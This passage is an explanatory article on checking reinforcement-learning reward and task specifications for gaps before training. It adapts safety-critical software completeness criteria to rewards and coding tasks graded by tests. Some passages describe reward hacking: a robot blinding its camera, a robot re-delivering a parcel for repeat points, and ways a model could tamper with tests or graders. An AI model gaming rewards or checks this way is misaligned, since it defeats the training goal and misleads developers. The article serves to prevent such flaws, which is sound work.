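# Checking reward and task specifications for completeness before training

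## What is being checked and what "complete" means

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers long used it mainly for games and simulated robots, but developers of large language models now rely on it to teach models to write code, solve mathematical problems and operate software. In each case somebody has to write down the scoring rule and the situation in which it applies, and the system will learn whatever that definition rewards, including in cases its writer forgot.

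A completeness check is a systematic search of the written reward or task definition for forgotten cases before training begins. Safety engineers have run similar checks on the requirements of control software since the 1980s. Applying them to rewards takes some care, because a forgotten case looks different in a written reward than in a software requirement.

### The reward and everything around it

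Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated their argument with a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office, and the same robot will serve here. At any moment its world is in some state *s*: where the robot stands, where the dirt is, how full the battery is. The robot takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a next state *s′*. The reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) turns that transition into a number. One attempt, from its start to an ending condition, is an episode, and the return *G* is the sum of the rewards along it:

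*G* = *R*(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) + *R*(*s*₂, *a*₂, *s*₃) + …, with one term for each step.

A policy is the rule the system uses to pick its actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms also give later rewards less weight by applying a discount factor slightly below 1.

These definitions don't specify how the agent learns. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) builds on the fact that a reward function already ranks every possible behaviour, so a designer can judge it independently of the algorithm that will later optimise it. The designer can write down two episodes, add up the rewards in each, and see which total is higher. Without this property, there would be little point in examining a reward function before training.

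The definition has two parts, the reward and the task specification. The task specification covers what the system can observe and do, where it starts, when it has to stop, and who or what grades the result.

| Part of the task specification | Office-cleaning robot | Bug-fixing task for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Camera images, battery level | Problem statement, files, output of commands |
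| Actions and tools | Driving, vacuuming, mopping | Editing files, running programs |
| Starting states | Position of the robot and of the mess | A code repository at one point in its history |
| Ending conditions | Office clean, robot out of the room | The model submits its change |
| Time limit | One hour | A cap on minutes or on length of output |
| Grader | A program that counts messes in the camera image | A test suite |

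Reinforcement learning software mirrors this list. In Gymnasium, a programming interface documented on the Farama Foundation's *Env* page, a reset function puts the environment into an initial state, and each later step returns an observation, a reward and two flags. One flag marks that the episode terminated, and the other that something truncated it, typically a time limit. The time limit is optional, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*.

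The terms are different for language models. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, use "environment" for the available actions and their surroundings, and "task" for a prompt together with its grader, but they warn that usage varies. The grader may be a set of unit tests or another language model that marks the attempt against a rubric. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a coding task as a problem statement, a starting repository and a verifier that issues a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end. This reward function fits on one line, but almost all of its content is in the test suite, so checking it requires reading the tests.

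Often the first obstacle is that nobody has written the full definition down in one place. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers on autonomous driving in detail and found only one that thoroughly described the reward function, the discount factor, the ending conditions and the length of a time step. They had to write to the papers' authors for the rest. They suspect that papers with such omissions are more likely to have flawed rewards, but they did not test this.

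### When the reward pays for the wrong thing

Suppose an office-cleaning robot earns reward whenever it sees no mess. Amodei and colleagues point out that it might switch off its vision or cover the mess with something it can't see through. The mismatch between this reward and the goal of a clean office is a reward misspecification, and the robot is reward hacking if it switches off its vision to collect the reward.

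*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification as a failure to preserve the designer's order of preference. For at least one pair of outcomes, the designer prefers one but the reward scores the other at least as highly. For hacking, the paper cites a stricter formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which optimising the imperfect reward strictly lowers expected performance on the true one. A misspecified reward can go years without causing harm if no learner is good enough to find the flaw. Because hacking is something a trained system does, a check before training can only look for misspecification, which is a property of the document itself.

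A reward can be misspecified even if it omits nothing. If the robot's designer sets the same penalty for a broken vase as for a crumb, the reward accounts for every case but is still wrong.

### Why nobody can write down everything

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, has worked on completeness in software requirements since the mid-1980s. In *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (2000), she calls absolute completeness a theoretical goal that most specifications probably cannot reach, and remarks that the only truly complete specification of a thing would be the thing itself.

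Economists and lawyers similarly concluded that people cannot write complete contracts. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, which makes it formally the same object as a reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give several reasons why people cannot write one: they fail to imagine some circumstances, others take too much effort to work out, and some could never be observed or proved. Even a contract that looks finished has gaps. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

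Incomplete contracts between people do limited damage, because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a worker paid a fixed amount for each box carried across a room with a robot rewarded the same way. When a vase appears in the path, the worker walks around it, since everyone understands that the contract contains an implied term about breakages. The robot's reward has no implied terms, so the robot ignores the vase. A present-day language model has learned from human writing that people dislike broken vases, but the reward doesn't refer to that knowledge, and training reinforces the behavior that the reward scores highly.

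Leveson therefore replaces the absolute goal with a relative one. A specification is sufficiently complete if it distinguishes desired implementations from undesired ones with respect to the properties that designers and customers care about. For safety-critical systems, she suggests taking those properties from the system's safety constraints, which can come from a hazard analysis, a structured search for ways the system could contribute to harm. By the same standard, a training reward and its task are sufficiently complete if they contain enough detail to separate wanted from unwanted behaviour in the respects the designers care about.

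Reviewers cannot tell whether a reward function is complete by looking at it alone, because they have to compare it with a list of what the designers care about. If both the list and the reward function omit unbroken vases, for example, the check will not reveal the omission.

Careful reading is no substitute for a method of checking completeness. Leveson cites experiments in which people given an incomplete representation of a problem solved it worse than people given none, because they assumed the representation was complete. Experts made the same assumption even when the missing facts were ones they could be expected to know.

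### Undefined behaviour and numbers nobody chose

A software requirement has a gap when no rule covers some case. Leveson models control software as a machine with a finite number of states, in which each move from one state to another has a condition. For every state, the conditions on the outgoing moves must together cover all possibilities, including the possibility that no input arrives for some time. Her worked example is a switch that powers up a device when an aircraft descends below 2,000 feet. If a version of it had one rule for altitudes above 2,000 feet and another for altitudes below, no rule would apply at exactly 2,000 feet. The software's behaviour there would be undefined, and a reviewer or a program could identify the missing case.

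Her specification language makes gaps even easier to see. Writers must fill in each field or mark it as not applicable, so later readers know that somebody considered the case. In one example, an altimeter reading becomes "obsolete" when it is more than two seconds old. Every variable that describes the outside world must include "unknown" as a possible value and start with it, because many accidents came from software that assumed nothing had changed while the computer was off.

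A disciplined notation shows a missing rule as a blank. In ordinary prose the same gap is easy to miss, and a programmer who runs into it will pick a behaviour without telling anyone. But as Leveson notes, covering all the listed conditions does not guarantee that the list contains every relevant assumption about the environment.

A reward function by definition assigns a number to every combination of state, action and next state, so a reviewer who literally applied the software rule that every case must have a value would pass every reward function. In *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a system for training coding agents, the reward is the score of the patch if the agent successfully submitted one, and "0, otherwise". These two cases cover every possible outcome. As written, the second gives the same zero to an agent that gave up, an agent that ran out of time and an agent whose sandbox crashed.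 Zero may be a good choice for all three, but the formula does not show whether anyone chose it deliberately.

A forgotten case can still earn a nonzero total reward. For example, a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box still collects the full reward for the box. Breaking the vase doesn't change the total, and Amodei and colleagues say that in this sense the objective implicitly expresses indifference to it.

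The effect of a default reward of zero depends on the other rewards. Suppose the cleaning robot loses 1 point a minute and gains 20 when the room is clean, and the episode ends when the room is clean or the robot leaves it. A thorough clean takes 30 minutes and returns 20 − 30 = −10. Driving straight out of the door takes one minute and returns −1. The designer never thought about leaving, so its reward stayed at the default of zero, and the robot scores higher by leaving than by cleaning. If each minute earned a point instead, the robot would score highest by waiting until the end of the hour to finish cleaning.

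*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in imitation learning, in which the system infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Common algorithms assigned zero reward, often implicitly, to whatever follows the end of an episode. In the paper's three-state example, the expert goes from the start to a middle state and then to the goal. With a standard, always positive reward formula, a discount factor of 0.99 and the paper's calculated values, that route returns about 0.77, while a route that doubles back once before reaching the goal returns about 1.06. The paper's remedy is to learn an explicit reward for the state after the end instead of relying on the default. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that exposes the same error. It also shows that the faulty algorithm scores misleadingly well when the bias happens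 to favour the intended behaviour.

A similar problem arises with language models when an answer hits the length limit. *DAPO* (2025) reports that such answers received a punitive reward "by default", which punished sound reasoning for being long. Leaving the cut-off answers out of the update made training markedly more stable. But leaving them out is also a choice about what to reward. In *EasyPPO* (2026), when the learning algorithm ignored cut-off answers entirely, the finished answers improved while the share of cut-off ones rose towards 100%. The algorithm was maximising the average reward of finished answers, and nothing pushed the model to finish. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that the better choice depends on the limit. Leaving cut-off answers out helped under tight limits and made almost no difference at 24,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but at 32,000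 the penalty worked better. Since no default is right for every task, somebody has to choose how to treat cut-off answers for the task at hand.

A zero is most troublesome when it records an outcome that never happened. In an audit of early training attempts, the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that roughly 16% contained at least one sandbox failure that the model did not cause. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model in 147 environments and had to repair failures that killed whole sessions in 49 of them, and language-model graders that timed out or returned no verdict, among other faults, in 11. If the environment grades such a failure as zero, training treats the zero as a real outcome. Zarov and colleagues add that these false zeros correlate with what the system was doing, so they bias learning in a particular direction instead of averaging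 out as noise.

Several teams now drop such episodes from training, as Du and colleagues do with execution failures. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) explains that with a reward of 0 or 1, the learning algorithm cannot distinguish a server crash from a genuine failure. It is hard to tell who caused a crash, because an agent that can run arbitrary code can cause any of these failures itself. The paper's team drops an episode only when the server reports the fault as its own, and knows of no exact way to separate server faults from those the agent caused.

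An ordinary reward has no counterpart to Leveson's "unknown", but one branch of theory has introduced one. In the formalism of *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the system receives either a number or a separate symbol meaning that it did not observe the reward, as when a human supervisor has left the room. The supervisor's absence changes neither the task nor the quality of the work, but in a conventional set-up, a careless implementation would record it as zero.

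A reviewer of a reward has to ask whether someone chose each value knowing which cases it covers. Much of this can be answered by reading the specification. A reader of the *SWE-MiniSandbox* formula can see before training that it treats a crash the same as a failed attempt, but could not have predicted from it that 16% of attempts would involve a faulty sandbox. The practical question is which misspecifications a designer could find by reading and analysing the specification before training. Conventional software offers several decades of evidence on this, while AI training offers only a few years.

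## The completeness criteria used for safety-critical software

Leveson's research group began studying completeness after noticing that it was important and that little had been written about it. Matthew Jaffe wrote a dissertation on the subject. *Completeness, Robustness, and Safety in Real-Time Software Requirements Specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989) calls a set of requirements internally complete if it is closed with respect to the questions and inferences that its own contents allow. For example, if a specification gives the conditions for opening a valve, a reader can ask when the valve closes. If the specification doesn't answer that question, it is not internally complete.

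Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991), in *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*, turned the idea into 26 criteria, by Leveson's count. They considered only behaviour visible from outside the software, and they defined the criteria for an abstract machine so that engineers could apply them to any notation. By 2000 the list had grown to about 60. Many of the additions concern displays and operators who lose track of which mode an automated system is in.

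According to lecture slides by Leveson (2004), *Software System Safety*, the group derived the criteria by matching the parts of a control loop to the parts of a state machine and working out what completeness would mean for each part. They then added basic engineering principles, such as the use of feedback, and lessons from accidents. Some of the criteria are therefore close to theorems, while others reflect the failures known when they were written. Leveson separates absolute criteria, which the requirements of every safety-critical control system must satisfy, from heuristics that help a reviewer find missing requirements in a particular system.

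Engineers turned the criteria into checklists for radar systems, for a module of a planned space station, and for medical device inspectors. They told Leveson's group that the criteria helped them find important flaws but were hard to apply as a checklist.

### The altitude switch in full

Steve Miller of the avionics company Rockwell Collins wrote the original, unpublished specification for the switch that powers up a device below 2,000 feet. Leveson rewrote it in her own specification language. *Developing High Assurance Avionics Systems with the SCR Requirements Method* (Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer, 2000), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, presents another version, written using a method based on tables. Having both versions is useful because they treat some cases differently.

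The switch reads three altimeters. One is analogue and reports only whether the aircraft is above or below the threshold, while the other two are digital and report a height in feet. Each altimeter sends a status signal that distinguishes a real measurement from test data or a fault. The pilot has an inhibit button, which stops the switch from turning on the device, and a reset, which returns the switch to its initial state. The switch sends a power-on signal to the device and a regular pulse to a separate watchdog timer. If the switch fails, the pulse stops and a fault lamp comes on in the cockpit.

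In Leveson's version the switch sends the power-on signal when five conditions hold at once:

- the switch is operating normally;
- nobody has inhibited it;
- the device is not already on;
- the altitude is below the threshold;
- the previous altitude was at or above the threshold.

The last condition comes from a requirement about restarts. If someone turns the switch off while the aircraft is below 2,000 feet, the device must stay off until the aircraft has climbed above the threshold and descended through it again.

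### The requirements state machine

Jaffe and Leveson's group called their abstract machine a requirements state machine. It has seven parts, (Σ, *Q*, *q*₀, *P*ₜ, *P*ₒ, γ, δ), and each criterion applies to one or more of them.

| Part | Meaning | Example from the altitude switch | What the criteria cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ | Input and output variables | Altimeter readings, reset, power-on signal | Use of every sensor input; output values that never occur |
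| *Q* and *q*₀ | The states and the initial state | Startup, operational, fault detected; the switch begins in startup | Behaviour at startup and shutdown |
| *P*ₜ | Trigger conditions, which test the inputs | "A valid altimeter reads below 2,000 feet" | Values and timing of inputs; the three robustness rules |
| *P*ₒ | Output conditions, which constrain the outputs | "The power-on signal goes high within 50 milliseconds" | Values and timing of outputs; how fast the surroundings can absorb them |
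| γ: *Q* × *P*ₜ → *P*ₒ | Which output follows from a state and a trigger | Operational, and the aircraft descends through the threshold: send the signal | Feedback on whether the output worked; graceful degradation |
| δ: *Q* × *P*ₜ → *Q* | Which state follows from a state and a trigger | Operational, and the device does not respond: go to fault detected | Paths between states, including paths to safety |

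When a trigger condition becomes true, the mapping γ gives the output and the mapping δ gives the next state. The machine does not describe data structures or algorithms, so two programs with quite different code can satisfy the same specification.

The criteria for the variables in Σ are the easiest to apply, since a reviewer only has to compare two lists. If the sensors send a value that no rule uses, the writer has probably forgotten a function. The writer has probably also left something out if no rule produces one of the output values, as when a valve can be open or closed but the specification gives conditions only for opening it. Leveson found few absolute criteria for δ, which determines the paths between states, because most depend on what the system is for.

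### Three robustness rules

A robust system, in Leveson's sense, detects violations of its assumptions about the environment and responds appropriately. For a state machine, she reduces this to three rules. Let *q* be any state, and let *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ be the trigger conditions on the transitions out of *q*, including any that lead back to *q*.

1. For every possible input, *q* has a defined behaviour.
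2. The conditions together cover every possibility: *p*₁ ∨ *p*₂ ∨ … ∨ *p*ₙ is true whatever values the variables take. The symbol ∨ means "or", and a formula that is always true is a tautology.
3. If no input arrives for a stated period, some transition out of *q* fires. This is a timeout.

The second rule, the covering condition, is the one best suited to calculation. Suppose the switch must determine from its three altimeters whether the aircraft is below the threshold. Let *B* stand for "at least one altimeter gives a valid reading below the threshold" and *A* for "at least one gives a valid reading at or above it". A natural first attempt has two rules. If *B* is true, the aircraft is below the threshold, and if *A* is true, it is at or above the threshold.

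The disjunction *A* ∨ *B* is false when no altimeter gives a valid reading, so these rules don't cover that case. They also conflict when the altimeters disagree, since *A* and *B* are then both true. A separate criterion forbids this by requiring deterministic behaviour, meaning that at most one transition can apply at a time. Three conditions repair both faults:

| Condition | Altitude |
|---|---|
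| *B* | Below threshold |
| *A* ∧ ¬*B* | At or above threshold |
| ¬*A* ∧ ¬*B* | Cannot be determined |

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The second and third conditions together amount to ¬*B*, so the disjunction of all three is *B* ∨ ¬*B*, which is always true. No two of them can hold at once. A program can test both properties. The designers chose to let one low reading outweigh two high ones, and neither property shows whether that choice is good.

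Leveson's specification splits the third case in two. The altitude "cannot be determined" when all three altimeters report a failure or a test in progress. It is "unknown" when all three have been silent for two seconds, at startup, and after a reset. Neither description covers mixtures, such as one silent altimeter and two that report failure. Leveson presents the table as a partial example, and a full specification may well have had a rule for this. Still, a reviewer who had approved the plain "neither" version would have to check again after the split, because the two new cases can miss situations that the original case covered.

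Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer avoid the gap by using only two values. In their table, the variable for "aircraft below threshold" is true if *B* holds and false otherwise. Such a pair of conditions always passes the covering test, but it gives "no altimeter works" the same value as "the aircraft is high". The "0, otherwise" in a reward formula passes for the same reason. Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer did this on purpose, first specifying ideal behaviour with perfect sensors, which took seven variables and four tables and fitted on one page. They then added a variable for altimeter failure and a fault mode. Without that second step, the specification would have covered every case but had no response to a broken sensor.

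Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer also found a case that their own tables leave open. After sending the power-on signal, the switch waits for the device to come on. The table for that mode has rows for the device coming on, for a reset and for the timeouts, but none for the pilot pressing inhibit. They list this among the questions their analysis raised, but don't answer it. Either keeping the signal on or withdrawing it might be right, but the first robustness rule requires the specification to state which.

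Most of the numbers in the specification come from the third rule. In Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer's version, the switch enters its fault mode if initialisation takes more than 0.6 seconds, if the device takes more than two seconds to come on, or if all three altimeters fail for two seconds. Without those limits, the switch could wait forever in a state even though that state has a rule for every input that arrives.

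### Sixteen questions in plain English

The formal criteria are hard to follow for anyone who doesn't work with state machines. The software engineer Robyn Lutz reworded some of them as 16 questions in ordinary English, which circulate as a *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems* under the names of Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues. The table paraphrases the questions and sorts them by the kind of gap they expose, keeping Lutz's numbers.

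| Group | Questions |
|---|---|
| Input handling | 1. Does every input have a specified response to values outside its range? |
| | 3. Is there a response to an input that arrives when it shouldn't? |
| | 4. Does a given input always send the software down the same path? |
| | 9. Does the software use all the data its sensors send? |
| Timing | 2. If an expected input fails to arrive, how long does the software wait, when does it start counting, and after what point can a late input no longer change the result? |
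| | 5. What are the earliest and latest times at which each input counts as valid? |
| | 6. What are the lowest and highest arrival rates for each input, and does the software check for overloaded channels? |
| | 7. Can the software miss events while its interrupts are off? |
| | 8. Can it produce output faster than the receiver can use it, and what happens then? |
| State transitions | 10. Can anything that arrives before startup, while offline or after shutdown affect the next start? |
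| | 11. If the software responds to an error by running at reduced performance, is the reduction predictable? |
| | 12. Does recovery from an error include enough delay to prevent a premature return to normal? |
| | 14. Can the software reach all its modes and modules? |
| | 15. If there is a hazard analysis, does every path out of a hazardous state lead to a low-risk one? |
| Environment assumptions | 13. Where appropriate, does the software compare the real effects of its outputs with the expected ones? |
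| | 16. Which inputs, if lost, could lead to a hazardous state or block recovery from one? |

Only two of the questions fall under environment assumptions, and both concern the software's connection to its sensors and actuators. A reviewer can answer most of the others from the specification alone.

### Input handling

For a digital altimeter, Leveson's specification gives an expected range of −20 to 2,500 feet. The switch treats anything lower as −20 and anything higher as 2,500. An airliner at cruising height therefore registers as 2,500 feet, which does no harm, because the switch only needs to know which side of 2,000 the aircraft is on. (The diagram in the same paper starts the range at −50, so even a specification written to demonstrate completeness can contain two different limits for one variable.)

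The longer list of criteria requires the software to treat inputs that arrive without a cause as abnormal. These are easier to overlook than out-of-range values. *System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability* (Atherton, 2005) gives an example from jet engine control software. The software used a rise in turbine temperature to detect that the fuel had ignited, but it checked for the rise only after commanding the fuel valve to open. If the temperature rose before that, the software could not detect the problem.

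In a thesis Leveson supervised at MIT, Atherton matched several past incidents at an engine manufacturer to the criteria. Atherton already knew what had gone wrong, so the cases illustrate what each criterion means but are weak evidence that a reviewer would have caught the fault in advance.

### Timing

Every input to the altitude switch has a load assumption as well as a range. For example, digital readings should arrive about once a second, and never less than 100 milliseconds apart. Leveson singles out such assumptions as especially critical and often missing. Her *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* describes an F-18 that crashed after a mechanical failure made inputs reach the computer faster than its designers had expected. The software could not handle the load and had no way to fail gracefully.

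When inputs arrive too slowly, software may act on stale data. The altitude switch limits this risk with its two-second expiry. Atherton describes an engine whose two control computers exchanged readings without such an expiry. When a pressure reading went out of range in one computer, it substituted the last good value and sent that to the other, which didn't account for the substitution or the value's age. Atherton concludes that every external input should carry a status giving its age and whether it was measured or substituted.

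Commands can also become outdated before they are carried out. A pilot's request to start the engine could arrive while one of the computers was still running its power-up checks. The computer acted on the request only after the checks had finished, and it could not distinguish an old request from a new one because the software did not time-stamp such inputs. Outputs can become outdated in the same way, so Leveson recommends a maximum age for any command that may have to wait, after which the receiver should not carry it out.

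The criteria require a rule for overload, when inputs exceed the stated rate or outputs exceed what the receiver can handle. If the rule is to drop some functions, the loss should be gradual and the operators should know about it. The software should also wait before restoring full service, because otherwise it can switch repeatedly between reduced and full service when the load is near the limit.

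### State transitions

According to Leveson, most accidents happen during startup or shutdown, or while a system is changing modes, especially when it leaves normal operation. The altitude switch returns to "unknown" at startup and after any mode in which the computer was not processing inputs, so it has to measure the altitude again before it can act. A counter or signal that survives a shutdown can also unintentionally affect the next start, which is the subject of Lutz's tenth question.

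A reachability check covers the paths both into and out of each state. If no sequence of inputs leads to a state, either the state is unnecessary or the specification is missing a transition to it. If a state has no way out, the system can get stuck in it. The only way out of the fault mode in Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer's version is the pilot's reset, so even after a brief fault clears by itself, the switch stays out of action until the pilot presses the button. The designers may well want this, but Atherton found that engine makers differ. One system held a detected fault until the pilot cleared it, while others cleared it automatically after a period without further signs of trouble.

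Most commands also need a counterpart that undoes them. Leveson's format has a field for this, and for the power-on signal she wrote that other components turn the device off, but that she does "not know which ones". Because she wrote this instead of leaving the field blank, the next engineer knows there is something to find out.

The criteria require every hazardous state to have a path to a safe state or, where none exists, to a state of minimum risk. Leveson adds a criterion about lost inputs. An output has a soft failure mode if losing some input *could* prevent it, and a hard failure mode if losing that input *will* prevent it. Outputs that reduce a hazard should have neither failure mode, so that a single broken sensor cannot block them, while outputs that increase a hazard should have both, so that a broken sensor tends to stop them. In the altitude switch, one valid altimeter is enough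 to establish that the aircraft is low, so losing any one altimeter does not in itself block the power-on signal.

Leveson also found a mistake in her own first draft by checking it against the criteria. She had used a single set of modes for both the condition of the switch (starting, operational or faulty) and whether the pilot had inhibited it. Modes in one set have to exclude each other, but a switch can be operational and inhibited at the same time, so she needed two sets.

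### Environment assumptions

The three robustness rules guarantee only that some transition is always available, so Leveson warns that they can miss assumptions about the environment. Many of these assumptions are specific to one application, such as the conditions under which an aircraft may fire its reverse thrusters, and no general list could contain them.

The covering condition cannot reveal a variable that is missing from the specification, as one of Leveson's accident cases shows. A test pilot in an F-16 gave the command to raise the landing gear while the aircraft was standing on the runway. The computer raised the gear, and the aircraft was damaged. Suppose the requirement had two conditions, "the pilot commands gear up" and "the pilot does not". Their disjunction is a tautology, so the covering condition holds, even though the software did not check for weight on the wheels. Similarly,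 a weapons computer kept an aircraft balanced by releasing bombs and empty fuel tanks evenly from both sides, even when the aircraft was upside down. The bomb or tank dented the wing and rolled off.

If Leveson's trigger is read literally, the altitude switch also depends on an unstated assumption that at least one altimeter is working when the aircraft descends through 2,000 feet. Suppose all three altimeters report a fault for one second, just as the aircraft passes that altitude. The recorded altitude goes from "at or above" to "cannot be determined" and then to "below". The power-on rule requires "below" to come directly after "at or above", so the device stays off for the rest of the descent, even though the specification has a rule for every step of this sequence.

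General criteria can still help in two ways. The first is by requiring feedback. For each output, the software should have an input that shows whether the output took effect, and a response for when that input is missing, early, late or wrong. Leveson's switch records a fault unless the device reports that it is on within a few seconds of the signal. Feedback can expose the consequences of a false assumption while there is still time to react, though it doesn't identify the assumption.

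The second is a place to write down assumptions. Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer's method has one relation for what the system must do and another for the constraints that physical laws and the surroundings impose. Leveson's format has a comment field. Her rule sends the power-on signal even if the switch has no information about whether the device is already on, and she explains in the comment that she assumes a second signal cannot damage the device. An engineer who knows the device can confirm or reject that assumption in a minute, but could hardly have worked it out from the rule.

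Atherton's main case shows what happens when nobody writes such a reason down. In testing on an aircraft, a jet engine's control computers scheduled the maximum possible fuel flow during a start, and a brief fireball appeared at the back of the engine. The fuel valve failed to close when the pilots commanded a shutdown. The software had already been through extensive verification. Later analysis found about seven requirements errors in the affected part of the software, only two of them new in that version.

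One of the errors was a gap in the covering condition. The software could enter ground-test mode only if the engine's core shaft was standing still, but the specification had no rule for what to do in that mode if the shaft began to turn. The only exit was the pilot's start switch. The designers had reasoned that a second exit would be redundant because the shaft could not turn unless the engine had started, which required the switch. A separate, inadvertent change then made the software recognise the switch only when the shaft speed was above 500 revolutions per minute. Because the software held its shaft-speed reading at zero in ground-test mode, it could never recognise the switch and leave that mode.

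Atherton asked Leveson whether omitting a condition matters if the environment makes that condition impossible. Leveson recommended including it anyway, because the extra rule takes little effort to add and will already be in place if a later change makes the condition possible.

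## Turning the criteria into questions about a reward and its task

Control software chooses the next action, while a reward function only scores what happened. Most of Leveson's criteria still apply to rewards if the reviewer asks how much reward each case gets, and whether a case the designer likes less gets more.

Several groups have brought parts of requirements engineering to reinforcement learning. *GO4RES* (Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, 2026) breaks a goal such as "Rover parks autonomously" into smaller goals until a sensor can measure each one, then assembles the reward from the measurements. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) presents a form on which developers explain what a system optimises and why. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends that developers report their reward designs explicitly. Schäfer, Rehrl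 and colleagues argue in *Toward a Structured Reinforcement Learning Pipeline for Real-World Systems* that the field still lacks a standard engineering process that begins with careful problem formulation.

The questions in this section draw on such work, but they are a new translation of Leveson's criteria and not an established standard. Nobody has measured how many defects they help reviewers find.

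### Four steps

A warehouse robot will serve as the example. It earns 10 points for delivering a parcel, loses 5 for a collision and loses 0.1 for every step. An episode ends at delivery, at a collision or after 200 steps, and the designer applies no discount. The check has four steps:

1. Write the task down as states, events and endings.
2. List every signal that the reward or grader reads, and every recorded signal that it ignores.
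3. Ask the questions in each group.
4. Record each answer as "chosen", "not applicable, because …" or "open".

The robot's states are driving, blocked, delivered, collided and out of time, and the last three end the episode. The events are arrival, contact with an object, a step passing, and an aisle becoming blocked or clear. A plain list of these is enough for a review, though some researchers write the reward itself as a finite-state machine. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) cites several such notations, including the "reward machines" of Icarte and colleagues.

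The blocked aisle is the easiest state to forget because the reward doesn't mention it. A designer who lists states from the reward alone will write down the three endings, and none of the later questions will bring up the blocked aisle. Hazard analysis can supply some of the missing states. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt a hazard analysis method that Leveson developed. They look for actions that are too strong or too weak, too early or too late, missing, or of the right type but in the wrong context. A designer who asks when the robot might fail to move will quickly think of the blocked aisle.

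*MLREF* (2026), a system in which a language model writes reward functions, uses a prompt with a similar purpose. Before writing any code, the model must name unexpected behaviours that could lead to success and common failures in which the agent seems to make progress but never finishes. A human reviewer can ask about both.

The robot's reward uses a contact sensor, a step counter and a position estimate that detects arrival. The robot may also record its battery level, the weight on its platform and its distance from people, but the reward doesn't use these. In Chan and colleagues' method, this list comes from breaking down the goal, since each of the smallest goals needs a component to measure it. For example, a laser range sensor measures whether the rover keeps its distance from nearby objects. If no component can measure a goal, the designer has to add a sensor, find a substitute, or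 record that the reward doesn't cover the goal.

An answer is "chosen" if somebody picked the value knowing which cases it covers, and the entry should give the reason. "Not applicable" also needs a reason, because Leveson argues that the people who build and maintain a system need to know why a field didn't matter. Any other answer is "open", including a sensible-looking default that nobody remembers choosing.

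### The question list

The numbers in the table refer to the 16 plain-English questions that Lutz derived from the criteria of Jaffe and colleagues. The right-hand column gives the parallel question for a coding task graded by a test suite.

| Group and original number | Any reward and its task | Coding task graded by tests |
|---|---|---|
| Input handling, 1 | What does the reward pay when a reading or a grader's verdict is missing or out of range? | What does the model earn if the test run crashes or returns no result? |
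| Input handling, 3 | What does it pay for an event that comes at the wrong moment, such as arrival before pickup? | Do the tests pass before the model has changed anything? |
| Input handling, 4 | Does the same episode always earn the same reward, and which rule wins if two apply? | Do repeated test runs on the same code agree? |
| Input handling, 9 | Which recorded signals does the reward ignore, and why? | Which effects of the change does no test examine, such as edits to unrelated files? |
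| Timing, 2 | What does the reward pay at the time limit, and which endings pay less than that? | What does an unfinished change earn when time or output length runs out? |
| Timing, 5 | How old can a reading or verdict be when the reward uses it? | Can the grader pick up results from an earlier version of the code? |
| Timing, 6 and 8 | How often can a rewarded event occur, and can the system act faster than the grader can respond? | How many times can the model submit, and which submission counts? |
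| Timing, 7 | Can something important happen between two readings? | Can the model alter a file and restore it before grading? |
| State transitions, 10 | What carries over from one episode to the next? | Do files, processes or answers remain from an earlier attempt? |
| State transitions, 11 | Does partial success earn a predictable amount, and less than full success? | Can an empty or trivial change earn partial credit? |
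| State transitions, 12 | Can the system undo a rewarded event and earn the reward again? | Can the model break a passing test and earn credit for repairing it? |
| State transitions, 14 | Can the system reach the rewarded outcome from every starting state? | Does the reference solution pass in the environment that the model gets? |
| State transitions, 15 | Does every state have a path to a safe ending, and does that path pay more than the unsafe ones? | If the task is impossible, can the model report this, and what does it earn? |
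| Environment assumptions, 13 | Does the reward depend on the real effect of an action, or on a stand-in for it? | Does the grader run the program, or accept the model's description of it? |
| Environment assumptions, 16 | Which single signal, if lost or altered, would let a bad episode earn a high reward? | Can the model read or change the tests, the answers or the scoring program? |
| Environment assumptions, new | What has to be true of the world for a high return to mean that the job is done? | Which package versions, websites and outside services does the task rely on? |

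The question about undoing an event differs most from its original criterion, which concerns software that returns to normal operation too soon after an error. For a reward, the danger is that the system repeatedly undoes and redoes a rewarded event, collecting the reward each time. If delivery did not end the episode, and the robot could pick up the parcel and put it down again in ten steps, each round would earn it 10 − 1 = 9 points.

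The last row comes from a formula that Zave and Jackson introduced in requirements engineering and that *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies to machine learning:

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

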